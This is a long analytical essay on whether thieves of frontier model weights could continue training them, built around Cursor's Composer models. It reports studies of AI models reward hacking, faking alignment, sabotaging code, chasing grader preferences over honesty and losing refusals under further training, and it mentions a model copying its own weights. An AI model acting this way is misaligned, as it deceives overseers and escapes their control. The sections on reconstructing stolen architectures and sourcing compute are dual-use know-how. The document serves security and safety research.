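The Kimi rows show that Moonshot, the original developer, only matched Composer 2 with its later coding model, despite having its own post-training system. The benchmark is Cursor's, so it probably favors Cursor's models, and Moonshot was also building models for many other uses. Still, Cursor kept up in coding, the one area it cared about, without Moonshot's system.

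Cursor attributes the improvement to more training, harder environments and new methods, including the 25-fold increase in synthetic tasks described earlier. It has not published tests that separate their effects.

One of the new methods addresses a weakness of giving a single reward for a whole rollout. If the model makes 300 tool calls and one is to a tool that does not exist, it may get an error and still solve the task, so the mistake barely affects its reward. Cursor's training software goes back to the turn with the mistake and inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools. With the hint, the model gives the missing tool a much lower probability. The software then trains the model, on that turn only, to give probabilities closer to these even when the hint is absent.

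The teacher here is the same model with a little more information, so a thief could use the method without access to a better model. Something still has to find the mistake and write a useful hint, which is easy when the problem is a missing tool and much harder when it is a poor design decision made a hundred turns before it caused trouble.

### How much of the compute was Cursor's

Cursor's own training is usually said to account for about 75% of the compute behind Composer 2, and Moonshot's training of Kimi K2.5 for the rest. Cursor's technical report on Composer 2 gives no breakdown that would confirm this. For Composer 2.5, Amplifying, which tracks the market for AI coding tools, attributes to Cursor the statement that the model is "over 85% its own work", but does not say whether this means compute. Cursor also had a commercial reason to stress its own contribution once people knew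 which model it had started from.

If both figures do refer to compute, they imply a great deal of training. Let B be the compute that went into Kimi K2.5. A developer responsible for a share s of the total has spent

B × s / (1 − s)

which is 3B at 75% and about 5.7B at 85%. Cursor would then have spent nearly twice as much on Composer 2.5 as on Composer 2, unless the second figure also counts compute spent on the first model. Cursor does not say whether it started again from Kimi K2.5 or reused any of Composer 2's training.

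These shares include continued pretraining as well as reinforcement learning. Cursor has not said how large the continued pretraining stage was for either Composer, so reinforcement learning could account for most of the 5.7B or only a small part.

RAND argues that stolen weights save the thief the cost of training. By the figures above, starting from Kimi K2.5 saved Cursor about a quarter of the total compute for Composer 2 and 15% for Composer 2.5. The saving would have been very large for a team that only wanted to use Kimi K2.5, but a team that wanted a much better coding model would still have needed most of the compute. A stolen frontier model would presumably have taken more compute to train than Kimi K2.5, so the thief would save more in absolute terms, but the share saved would depend on how much further the thief wanted to train it.

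### Where the parallel with theft breaks down

Most of the differences between Cursor and a thief make continuing someone else's training look easier than it would be with stolen weights.

| | Cursor | A thief | Makes the thief's task look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Moonshot had documented it | May have to work it out | Easier than it is |
| Choice of model | Compared three and took the one that suited it | Takes whatever was accessible | Easier than it is |
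| Generators | Fireworks ran them, with Moonshot's permission | Has to run them privately | Easier than it is |
| Sandboxes and harness | Already ran both for its product | Has to build or rent them | Easier than it is |
| Tasks | Could see what developers ask for in real sessions | Has few users or none | Easier than it is |
| Experience | Had already trained Composer 1 and 1.5 | May never have done a large run | Easier than it is |
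| Product demands | Needed a fast, cheap and pleasant assistant | Can ignore most of this | Harder than it is |

Experience probably matters more than it appears from the table. Even after two earlier models, Cursor had to redesign its trainer. The old version tied how it divided experts among GPUs to how it divided individual matrices, which limited the size of mixture-of-experts model it could handle. Cursor separated the two and wrote its own low-precision kernels. It also built the trainer to keep running when other components failed, and during the Composer 2 run the training job survived many partial or complete outages of the generators and sandboxes. A new team would have to learn a good deal of this from failed runs.

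Fireworks' role is easier to replace. Cursor ran the trainer itself and used Fireworks only to generate rollouts. The open-source runs described earlier generated rollouts for models of similar size, though they did not have to coordinate generators on two continents.

Cursor's narrow aim could bias the comparison with a thief in either direction. Composer 2 specialized entirely in coding, where tests can check much of the work, and Cursor published no results for medicine, law or ordinary conversation. Its success is therefore weak evidence about continuing a general model's training across every field at once. But Composer would be a fairly good guide for a thief who cared only about software, or about breaking into it, and could specialize in the same way.

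The starting point matters most. In Cursor's original tests, Kimi K2.5 was 27.9 points behind GPT-5.4, the best model on CursorBench at the time, and Composer 2 closed 25.3 points of that gap. This was impressive, but Cursor was catching up. Kimi K2.5 still had plenty of coding tasks to learn from, and other companies had already shown that higher scores were possible. A thief with the best available model would start about where Cursor finished, with fewer useful tasks and no stronger model to copy. The thief's training might add far fewer points and still produce a much better model than Composer.

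### Other models from open weights, and Cursor's next step

INTELLECT-3 is an earlier example that started from a smaller model. Prime Intellect released it in November 2025 after training Z.ai's 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on up to 512 H200s. The company used prime-rl and reported better results in mathematics and coding than Z.ai's own post-trained version. Prime Intellect started from the base checkpoint, which Z.ai had not yet trained to act as an assistant, so INTELLECT-3 is good evidence that an outsider can build a competitive post-training process. It is weaker evidence than Composer that an outsider can continue someone else's process, because a thief would most likely have a model that had already been through a long reinforcement learning run.

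Cursor has since moved away from using another company's weights for its strongest models. When it released Composer 2.5, it was already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes the first model the two companies released together. The model's training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor that record how developers and agents work with code. A thief could not get data like this from a weight file, and could not easily collect it without a popular product.

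In the same announcement, Cursor describes how engineers specified a problem and how to verify a solution, and large groups of agents then built, tested and refined the environment. Cursor says some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build, and it counts this among the ways its previous model sped up work on the next. A thief could imitate part of this process, because a strong stolen model could do much of the agents' work, though not the engineers'.

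The announcement also gives a reason for caution about CursorBench. Cursor had accidentally included an old copy of its own code in Grok 4.5's training data, which gave the model an advantage on the benchmark, so the company left out the model's score. Cursor has not reported the same problem with Composer, but the accident shows how easily a private benchmark can end up in its owner's training data.

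SpaceX acquired Cursor in August 2026 (AlternativeTo, *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build*, 2026), and *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) covered the product's change of name on 30 November. Composer 2.5 is still the newest Composer listed in Cursor's *Models & Pricing*, alongside Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, although the company has promised more models of Composer's size. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, that model was built on a new, larger base and trained with a longer reinforcement learning run on tasks that take many hours. Cursor had suspected since Composer 2 that its rivals' models were larger than its own. If so, the size of Kimi K2.5 may have become a limit that more post-training could not remove, one problem that a thief with a frontier model would not have at the start.

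## How safety behaviour changes under further reinforcement learning

Cursor trained Composer 2 on coding tasks, and a thief would probably also choose tasks that a program can check. Such tasks rarely involve dangerous requests, so the trainer has few refusals to reward or penalize. Few of them test whether the model admits mistakes or stays within its permissions. Any refusals, honesty and respect for limits that remain afterwards come from the original developer's training. The new reward doesn't reinforce these behaviours, though it doesn't necessarily erase them.

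Stolen weights lack some safeguards even before any further training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers of closed models also rely on content filters and on enforcing their usage policies. These are separate from the weights, so they don't restrict a thief who copies only the weights.

Further training can weaken refusals as a side effect, or teach the model new bad habits if its graders reward the wrong behaviour. It is known that safety behaviour can be removed deliberately, but less clear how much it changes when nobody intends it to.

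### How training changes behaviour that nobody rewards

The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a formula for how fast GRPO makes a behaviour more common. If a behaviour appears in a share π of rollouts and those rollouts have a mean advantage A, each batch increases the logarithm of the behaviour's weight in the policy by

c × π × A

where c is a constant that depends on the training recipe. If rollouts with the behaviour score g standard deviations above the others, A is g(1 − π), and the increase is c × g × π(1 − π). A behaviour found in half of all rollouts therefore grows about 25 times as fast as one found in 1%. If the model never refuses a coding task, π is zero and the formula predicts no direct change in refusals.

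Reflection found that the model's behaviour after supervised fine-tuning predicted its later behaviour, but that reinforcement learning could greatly change how common a behaviour was. Predictions were more accurate when they took into account both the behaviour's initial frequency and its advantage under the reward.

Refusals can also change indirectly, if they depend on something that affects the reward. Suppose a model approaches half its tasks cautiously and half persistently. It refuses every dangerous request when cautious and 60% when persistent, or 80% overall. If training on coding tasks makes persistence three times as common as caution, and the change carries over to other requests, the refusal rate falls to 70% even though no grader rewarded a dangerous answer.

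*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this kind of indirect selection with the Price equation, which biologists use to relate changes in a trait to its covariance with reproductive success. The paper substitutes reward for reproductive success. Its experiment trained a model on school mathematics with GRPO and tracked features of the model's internal activity. A feature's initial correlation with reward indicated whether selection would strengthen or weaken it, but the size of the change varied. This supports the mechanism, but the experiment didn't measure refusals, so it doesn't show how much safety a model would lose.

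### Reinforcement learning compared with fine-tuning

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that supervised fine-tuning could weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data were harmless and the user meant no harm. Later work suggests that reinforcement learning usually changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. They gave GRPO a right-or-wrong reward and no penalty for drifting from the original model. They trained dozens of models with different settings, then tested older abilities such as general knowledge and programming. At similar performance on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all their old abilities, while the fine-tuned models lost a lot.

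The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task, which measures how much their output probabilities differ. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. Reinforcement learning usually keeps this divergence small because it trains on answers the model already gives, while supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards answers it would rarely write. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers from one trained with reinforcement learning, it forgot no more than the model that had produced the answers. Forgetting therefore depends on how much training changes the model's output probabilities, and a long reinforcement learning run could still change them a lot.

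Shenfeld and colleagues did not measure refusals, but Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) did in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, using models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In their experiments, reinforcement learning on mathematics or code lowered the share of harmful answers by an average of 3.2 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 24.8 points. The table breaks these averages down by run, using the paper's published rates for five sets of harmful requests (1,418 in total).

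| Starting model | Further training | Harmful answers before | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning on mathematics, REINFORCE++ | 60% | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning on mathematics, GRPO | 60% | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning on mathematics, GRPO | 26% | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning on code, GRPO | 15% | +0.6 |
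| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning on mathematics, GRPO | 15% | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning on mathematics, GRPO | 10% | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning, OpenThinker | 10% | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning, s1.1 | 10% | +34.3 |

The average improvement comes entirely from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to most of the requests before training. A stolen frontier model would be more like the Instruct models, which had already been through assistant training. In the three reinforcement learning runs that started from them, the rate of harmful answers rose by an average of 2.3 percentage points. On the largest test set, the 32-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, well beyond the reported sampling error. Reinforcement learning still did some damage, but only about a tenth as much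 as fine-tuning, so the "RL's Razor" result does seem to extend to safety.

Cho and colleagues also proved that reinforcement learning with a drift penalty leaves safety unchanged if safety and success are statistically independent. But the proof treats the model's answers to each prompt separately, while a real update changes weights that all prompts share. Their training runs also used a small drift penalty and stopped early, and a thief trying to reach the frontier might do neither.

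These results suggest that the order of training stages matters. If a thief began by fine-tuning the stolen model on expert solutions, the model might lose more of its tendency to refuse in that short stage than in the reinforcement learning that followed.

### Safety in reasoning models

Results from released reasoning models are more mixed. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, whose developer published one from each stage of training. The study used a judge model to measure how often the final answers gave real help with harmful requests from two benchmarks.

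| OLMo 3 7B checkpoint | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Reinforcement learning does not explain all of these increases. Between the two stages, the developer also trained both versions on pairs of better and worse answers, which raised the unsafe rate in both. The reinforcement learning that followed lowered the rate on SORRY-Bench.

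The choice of training tasks seems to matter a lot. Latif and colleagues also tested versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. On SORRY-Bench, the version trained to follow instructions gave unsafe answers 10.3% of the time, compared with 25.7% for code, 35.1% for mathematics and 55.7% for a general set of tasks. Only the last was worse than the base model. But the base model rarely refused to begin with, so these runs are weak evidence about how reinforcement learning would affect a model that starts with strong refusals.

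Longer reasoning can also make a model less safe without changing its weights. Latif and colleagues switched the thinking mode of four Qwen3 models on and off. Thinking raised the rate of unsafe final answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, although the increase for the largest, an 8-billion-parameter model, could have been due to chance. A thief who trained a model to reason longer might therefore see more unsafe answers even if the model's tendency to refuse had barely changed.

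*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in many reasoning models with weak safety training, signs of an intention to refuse stayed strong during the reasoning, then dropped sharply just before the answer. If the intention is still there, restoring refusals should be easier than teaching them from nothing. The paper also reports that training on a carefully chosen 1.7% of the usual data improved safety about as much as training on all of it.

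Other attempts to repair safety also worked. VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5-3B, gave unsafe responses 15.4% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the earlier model. Latif and colleagues reduced VibeThinker-3B's rate to 9.9% with 30 training prompts, while its accuracy on a mathematics test fell only from 93.0% to 92.5%. They ran the training once and used the same judge for training and testing, so the size of the gain is uncertain. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that adding a safety reward made 7- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning models safer without harming their reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports a similar result for a 671-billion-parameter model.

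The loss of refusals therefore seems to be more a choice by whoever trains the model than an unavoidable result of better reasoning. A company building a product has good reason to include safety tasks in training, but a thief might want a model that follows instructions honestly and have no interest in one that refuses dangerous requests.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

Flawed rewards can introduce new misbehaviour as well as let old behaviour fade. In a study published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to exploit graders, through extra training documents or its prompt, then trained it on real coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to pretend to be aligned, cooperate with malicious users and try to sabotage code, including the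 code for the study itself.

Ordinary safety training on chat conversations stopped the model from misbehaving in chat, but not when it worked as an agent. A thief who tested the model only in chat could miss the problem.

Three remedies worked: preventing the model from cheating, using a wider variety of situations in safety training, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to broader misbehaviour. A plausible explanation is that rewarding a model for cheating teaches it to be a rule-breaker only if cheating is against the rules. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes a related argument, that training determines a model's motives less tightly than its actions, which leaves room to influence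 those motives.

In separate work on inoculation prompting, Anthropic found that effective prompts were hard to choose in advance and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe the method as a partial remedy that can still leave undesirable behaviour.

MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately made cheating likely, so the study does not show how often this happens in normal training. A stolen model would also start with far more safety training than their pretrained model had. But a thief would probably rely on public graders with exploitable flaws, and might not notice that anything needed fixing.

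### Learning to serve the grader

A model can also learn to work out what its grader will reward and do that, whether or not doing so involves cheating. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model that decides not to fake a test result because the grader would probably detect it is seeking reward but not hacking it. A simple game-playing program can hack its reward by spinning a boat in circles to collect points, even though it has no concept of reward.

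Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, then compared their behaviour on the same tasks. In one set, the grader valued completing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and in the other, these values were reversed. The larger the difference in behaviour, the more the model's behaviour depended on what it believed the grader valued.

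They applied this test to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that trained only capabilities and included no safety training. To finish one task, the model had to break an explicit promise.

| Model | Measure | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early o3 checkpoint | Broken promises | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
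| Late o3 checkpoint | Broken promises | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint could behave honestly, but mostly did so when it believed the grader wanted honesty. Across 14 coding evaluations, later o3 checkpoints were also more likely to follow the grader's preferences on matters such as quotation marks, although the strength of the trend varied. Their responses to differences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed much less.

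Training that directly rewards cheating had an even larger effect. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, it raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that misalignment in current models increasingly resembles this pursuit of good scores.

The o3 run is close to what a thief might do, because it trained for capability without safety. But the result may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) used the same method on OLMo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. OLMo 3 is probably much smaller than o3 and had less reinforcement learning, which could explain the difference, but nobody has shown this.

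Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a general account of why such traits spread. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments.

Suppose a run spreads its rollouts evenly over 1,000 environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn extra reward in at most 0.1% of rollouts, while working out what the grader rewards could help in nearly all rollouts. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simplified mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can dominate even from a very rare start if the environments are varied enough.

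Combining many public task collections is the obvious way for a thief to find enough useful prompts. The variety helps the model learn general skills but may also train it to predict what its graders reward. Fixing each grader's flaws would reduce cheating but not necessarily reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what an accurate grader will reward still earns full reward.

### Safeguards built to survive further training

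Some developers and researchers try to build safeguards that later training cannot easily remove, but so far these have not held up well. Casper and colleagues report that within dozens of steps, adversarial fine-tuning can undo the best ordinary safety training and unlearning methods, which try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Inventors of tamper-resistant methods often report that their models withstand thousands of training examples or more, but when other researchers tested such methods, the best lasted only several hundred steps. Methods that resisted repeated fine-tuning also tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

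Even a defence that lasts thousands of steps may add little expense, since Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of that length could take minutes and cost tens of dollars. These tests involve deliberate attempts to remove a safeguard, so they do not show how long it would last during ordinary training on mathematics or code. But they give little reason to expect that a thief's intentions would be the only obstacle.

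Removing dangerous material before pretraining has worked better. Filtering out whole scientific fields can leave a model without dangerous knowledge, and further training on unrelated tasks has no obvious way to supply it. Filtering is less effective at producing general tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. Results also depend on how the developer filters the data, and one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. A model that lacks dangerous knowledge may still be able to use it when someone provides a scientific paper containing it.

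### What open models show about a stolen one

Open models are useful because researchers can test them before and after training, but they differ from closed frontier models in ways that affect safety. In tests by Latif and colleagues, three commercial models gave unsafe answers to between 2.5% and 5.5% of harmful requests, while small open models trained as assistants did so for 5.7% to 21.8%. A stolen model would probably start with stronger refusals than these open models, though filters on the commercial service could account for part of the difference. Stronger refusals might withstand more training, but training could also weaken them by a larger amount.

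The findings may also not apply to larger models or longer training, because most of the before-and-after comparisons used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and Cho and colleagues stopped their runs early. Composer 2 involved a much larger model and far more training, but its coding scores provide little evidence of whether that training changed Kimi K2.5's refusals.

A closed model may also have learned its safety behaviour during the same long reinforcement learning run that gave it its skills. OpenAI or Anthropic could test how well that behaviour survives by training a copy further on mathematics and code alone, and measuring refusals, honesty and reward-seeking at regular intervals. The o3 experiment comes closest to this, but it tracked a model that had not yet had safety training, while a thief would start with a safety-trained model.

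## What else a thief would need: architecture, compute, staff and time

Cursor could study Moonshot's documentation, rent chips under its own name and hire openly. Someone with a stolen closed model would have to work out how the model runs and find the chips to train it, without attracting attention and before newer models made the copy obsolete.

### Who would want to continue the training

Most motives for stealing weights don't involve further reinforcement learning. Banerjee suggests that an attacker might want a model without refusals for surveillance or weapons development, or might publish the weights out of a belief that AI should be open. Other states might pay $100 million or more for a copy, though Banerjee doubts it would be worth much if open models are only a few months behind. Selling access to the public would probably be unprofitable, because the original developer has more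 chips and lower costs. The developer could also recognize its own model, for example by training it to react to a secret phrase and then trying it on the suspicious service. Banerjee also includes theft by the model itself, which might copy its weights to an unmonitored computer.

Banerjee thinks an unreleased model is the most valuable kind to a thief trying to build better AI. Continuing the training makes sense mainly for this kind of thief, most likely a state or an AI company that already trains large models but is behind the leaders. Such a thief would have chips and engineers that a criminal group lacks.

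The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND points to leaked models from Meta and Mistral, but both companies had published designs for similar models, so neither leak shows how hard it is to reconstruct a secret design.

### Working out the architecture

Estimates of that difficulty vary enormously. One reply in the forum exchange *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* suggests trying each standard activation function (the simple formula a layer applies to its intermediate results) and keeping the one that scores best on benchmarks. Another reply puts the work at anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the architecture contains. It adds that getting Google's open model Gemma to work properly took a fair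 amount of effort, even with a paper and a faulty implementation to start from. But the same reply calls the scenario unrealistic because the thieves could probably steal important parts of the code too. A further reply agrees, and suggests the architecture would then not be too hard to work out.

The upper estimate seems far too high, because a thief can quickly test a guess by checking how well the assembled model predicts ordinary text. If there were ten unknown design choices with five plausible options each, there would be almost 10 million combinations, but a thief who could check each choice separately would need only 50 tests. The real number would be somewhere in between, since one wrong choice can hide whether the others are right.

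*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a 1.6-trillion-parameter open model, shows what a thief would have to guess.

| Part of DeepSeek-V4 | What the tensors would suggest | What they would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert scores | There is a router | The formula for the scores, which DeepSeek changed from the previous version |
| Experts in the first few layers | There is no ordinary router | The rule that assigns each token to experts by its ID, unless the file stores it as a table |
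| Links between layers | Several small matrices | 20 rounds of rescaling one matrix's rows and columns before use |
| Sparse attention | There is a component that ranks earlier text | How many of the ranked entries each token reads |
| Position information | Little or nothing | It affects only 64 dimensions, and the model applies the reverse operation to the output |

A thief could find numbers like 20 and 64 by searching, but someone would have to think of the reverse operation before a search could test it. DeepSeek warns that its description may omit small details and refers readers to its published code. Stolen code would therefore be more useful to a thief than a stolen design document.

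A thief may well get the architecture too. RAND considers it harder to secure than the weights, because many employees need to know it and a single engineer can remember it. Toner (2026) likewise warned in US Senate testimony that intrusions and insiders could give Chinese companies American developers' algorithmic secrets and training data as well as their models. With partial code, a good team would probably need weeks or months to work out the rest. Without any code, a model with several unpublished components could take much longer.

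The thief also needs the tokenizer, which converts text into numbered tokens. The weights contain a row of numbers for each token but do not record which piece of text it stands for. Every server that runs the model needs the tokenizer, so anyone who can reach the weights can probably reach it too. The prompt format, including the markers around tool calls, is easier to recover because it appeared constantly in training and the model would probably reproduce it. Small errors in the format would be harder to notice, since the model would still work, but less well.

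Writing the code is a smaller job than finding out what it should do. *MOLT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's reinforcement learning framework and reports how much code each model family needs. GLM-4.5 took 668 lines and DeepSeek-V3 took 1,451. Kimi K2, which closely resembles DeepSeek-V3, took only 34 more. Unusual components need more code. For GLM-5's form of attention, slime's developers wrote about 2,200 lines of layers and GPU kernels. MOLT's own reinforcement learning code is short enough for a coding agent to read in one go, so the stolen model could help adapt it once the model was running.

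Moving to different chips adds work, because kernels written for one manufacturer's processors don't run on another's. DeepSeek tested its method for running experts on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips, but the kernel it published with the report was for Nvidia. According to Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), DeepSeek has also published low-level software for Ascend and post-trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter model on about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. A top team can therefore post-train a model without Nvidia chips, at least if it designed the model itself.

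### Memory for a trillion parameters

The weights and optimizer state of a trillion-parameter model take about 14 terabytes, as described earlier. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) also counts the gradients, which bring the total to 20 bytes per parameter, or 20 terabytes.

| Stored during training | Precision | Terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights | 16-bit | 2 |
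| Gradients (the corrections for the current step) | 16-bit | 2 |
| Accumulated gradients | 32-bit | 4 |
| Master copy of the weights | 32-bit | 4 |
| Adam's two running averages | 32-bit each | 8 |

Hu and colleagues cite a run in which Nvidia's software trained Kimi K2 on 256 H100s at 8.86 seconds per step. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 20.5 terabytes. The full 20 terabytes would have left almost no room for intermediate results, so the software presumably stored some of these items more compactly. DeepSeek-V4's optimizer, Muon, needs only one running average for most weights, which saves up to 4 terabytes.

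A thief could also manage with less GPU memory than training normally requires. *ZeRO-Infinity* (2021) showed that a single machine with 16 GPUs and 512 gigabytes of GPU memory could train a trillion-parameter model by keeping most of the data outside GPU memory. *OOM* (2026) applies the idea to mixture-of-experts models, keeping the weights and optimizer state in ordinary memory and streaming them to the GPUs when needed. These methods save GPU memory but slow training, which is a problem for a thief racing against competitors.

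The generator needs its own copies of the model. In an 8-bit format, 16 H100s could hold one copy with about 280 gigabytes left for the KV caches of running rollouts. In the large runs described earlier, the generator used between half and five-sixths of the GPUs. At those shares, a run with 256 GPUs in the trainer would need 512 to 1,536 in total, which would cost about $37,000 to $111,000 a day at $3 per GPU-hour. Many companies could pay that daily rate, but the total cost depends on how long the run has to last.

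### How much compute a useful run takes

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* says there is little public data on reinforcement learning compute, and argues that such training has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's o1 and o3.

Composer 2 allows a rough estimate. Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi K2*, report that Moonshot pretrained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per token for each of the 32 billion active parameters, which gives

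6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

Kimi K2.5 came later and probably took more compute. At the 75% share discussed earlier, Cursor would have used three times as much compute on Composer 2, or about 9 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that reinforcement learning achieves 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining, because generating text uses chips inefficiently. On H100-class chips, the run would take 12.5 million to 50 million GPU-hours, or $38 million to $150 million at $3 per hour.

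| H100s available | Time at 20% of peak speed | Time at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 1.9 years | 7.6 years |
| 5,000 | 3.5 months | 14 months |
| 20,000 | 26 days | 3.5 months |

This estimate could be wrong by a large factor, because the 75% is unconfirmed and includes continued pretraining, and a stolen frontier model might use far more than 32 billion parameters per token. But it explains how 500 GPUs can run the loop on a trillion-parameter model and still make little training progress.

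A thief would also need compute for failed runs and experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for less than half of research compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, so a thief who divided compute similarly would need more than twice the amounts above. Companies that follow the leaders should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's spending is consistent with this but Z.ai's is not, and Epoch AI considers three companies too few to settle the question.

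The chips exist outside the leading labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and that the five best-equipped American developers together probably used less than half. A government or large cloud company could assemble 20,000 GPUs but would have to take them from other work.

### Chips in China

Chinese developers are an important case because they have the staff to use a stolen model but limited access to advanced chips. Washington bars sales of Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin processors to China. According to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), Washington loosened the rules for the older H200 in 2026, but conditions on the sales have slowed shipments and Beijing is reportedly reluctant to buy. Many Chinese companies have instead rented Nvidia chips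 in other countries. Huxiu cites an estimate that they could remotely use the equivalent of about a million H100s, three-quarters of them in Southeast Asia.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts these rentals. After a transition period that ends around February 2027, foreign data centres will need a licence to supply a company based in China with more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot cancelled a rental in Indonesia within days. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, say Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. A Chinese company that stayed below the limit could still run the training loop, but by the estimate above would take two to eight years to match what Cursor did.

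Other sources of chips remain. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a deal for 32 servers with chips that the US has banned from export to China. Moonshot disputes the documents. With the usual eight chips per server and 288 gigabytes per chip, those servers would have about 74 terabytes of memory, more than three times what the trainer needs. There are also reports of smuggling, and Huawei's chips are improving.

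So the shortage would slow a large Chinese developer without necessarily stopping it. Because chips are scarce, using them on a stolen model would also leave fewer for the company's own next model. Huxiu reports that user demand is already taking chips away from training in China and delaying flagship models.

### People and secrecy

The *Kimi K2* report lists 199 authors, but their work included the pretraining that a thief would skip. *MOLT* has 11 authors, who relied on existing software for much of the work and trained GLM-5.2 for only 28 updates. A thief would need people to handle the infrastructure, the tasks and graders, and the evaluations, and to reconstruct the architecture. A few dozen experienced people might be enough, not counting the experts who supply tasks, but nobody has published evidence for a number.

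An AI company could assign its own staff, but each of them would then be able to expose the theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how an AI developer can keep its methods secret. At the highest levels of protection, staff work in isolated facilities, with restricted travel and communication, and each knows only part of the project. They warn that such measures would change how a company works and conflict with productivity. A thief trying to keep the theft secret would face the same conflict. Many of the failures described earlier involve two systems that each look correct, such as a trainer and a generator that number experts differently. Such failures are hard to find if the engineers responsible for the two systems can't talk to each other.

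Hiring is harder still, because a recruiter can't tell candidates what they will work on. A state can reduce these problems by using its own data centres and employees with security clearance, but it may have fewer people who have run reinforcement learning at this scale. A private company may have those people, but customers, investors and cloud providers could ask why it is using so many of its chips for an undisclosed project.

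### How quickly the copy loses value

By the time such a team is working well, the stolen model may no longer be the best available. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on command-line agents, dates OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 to 9 July 2026 and Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 5 to 24 July. GPT-5.4 had been the strongest model in Cursor's tests four months earlier.

A stolen model's advantage also depends on how good the models anyone can download are. DeepSeek estimated that its open V4 model was three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. If that gap holds, and the thief needs three months to reconstruct the architecture and get training to work, a model stolen after its release would have at most three months of its lead left. Stealing it before release would add the time until the release.

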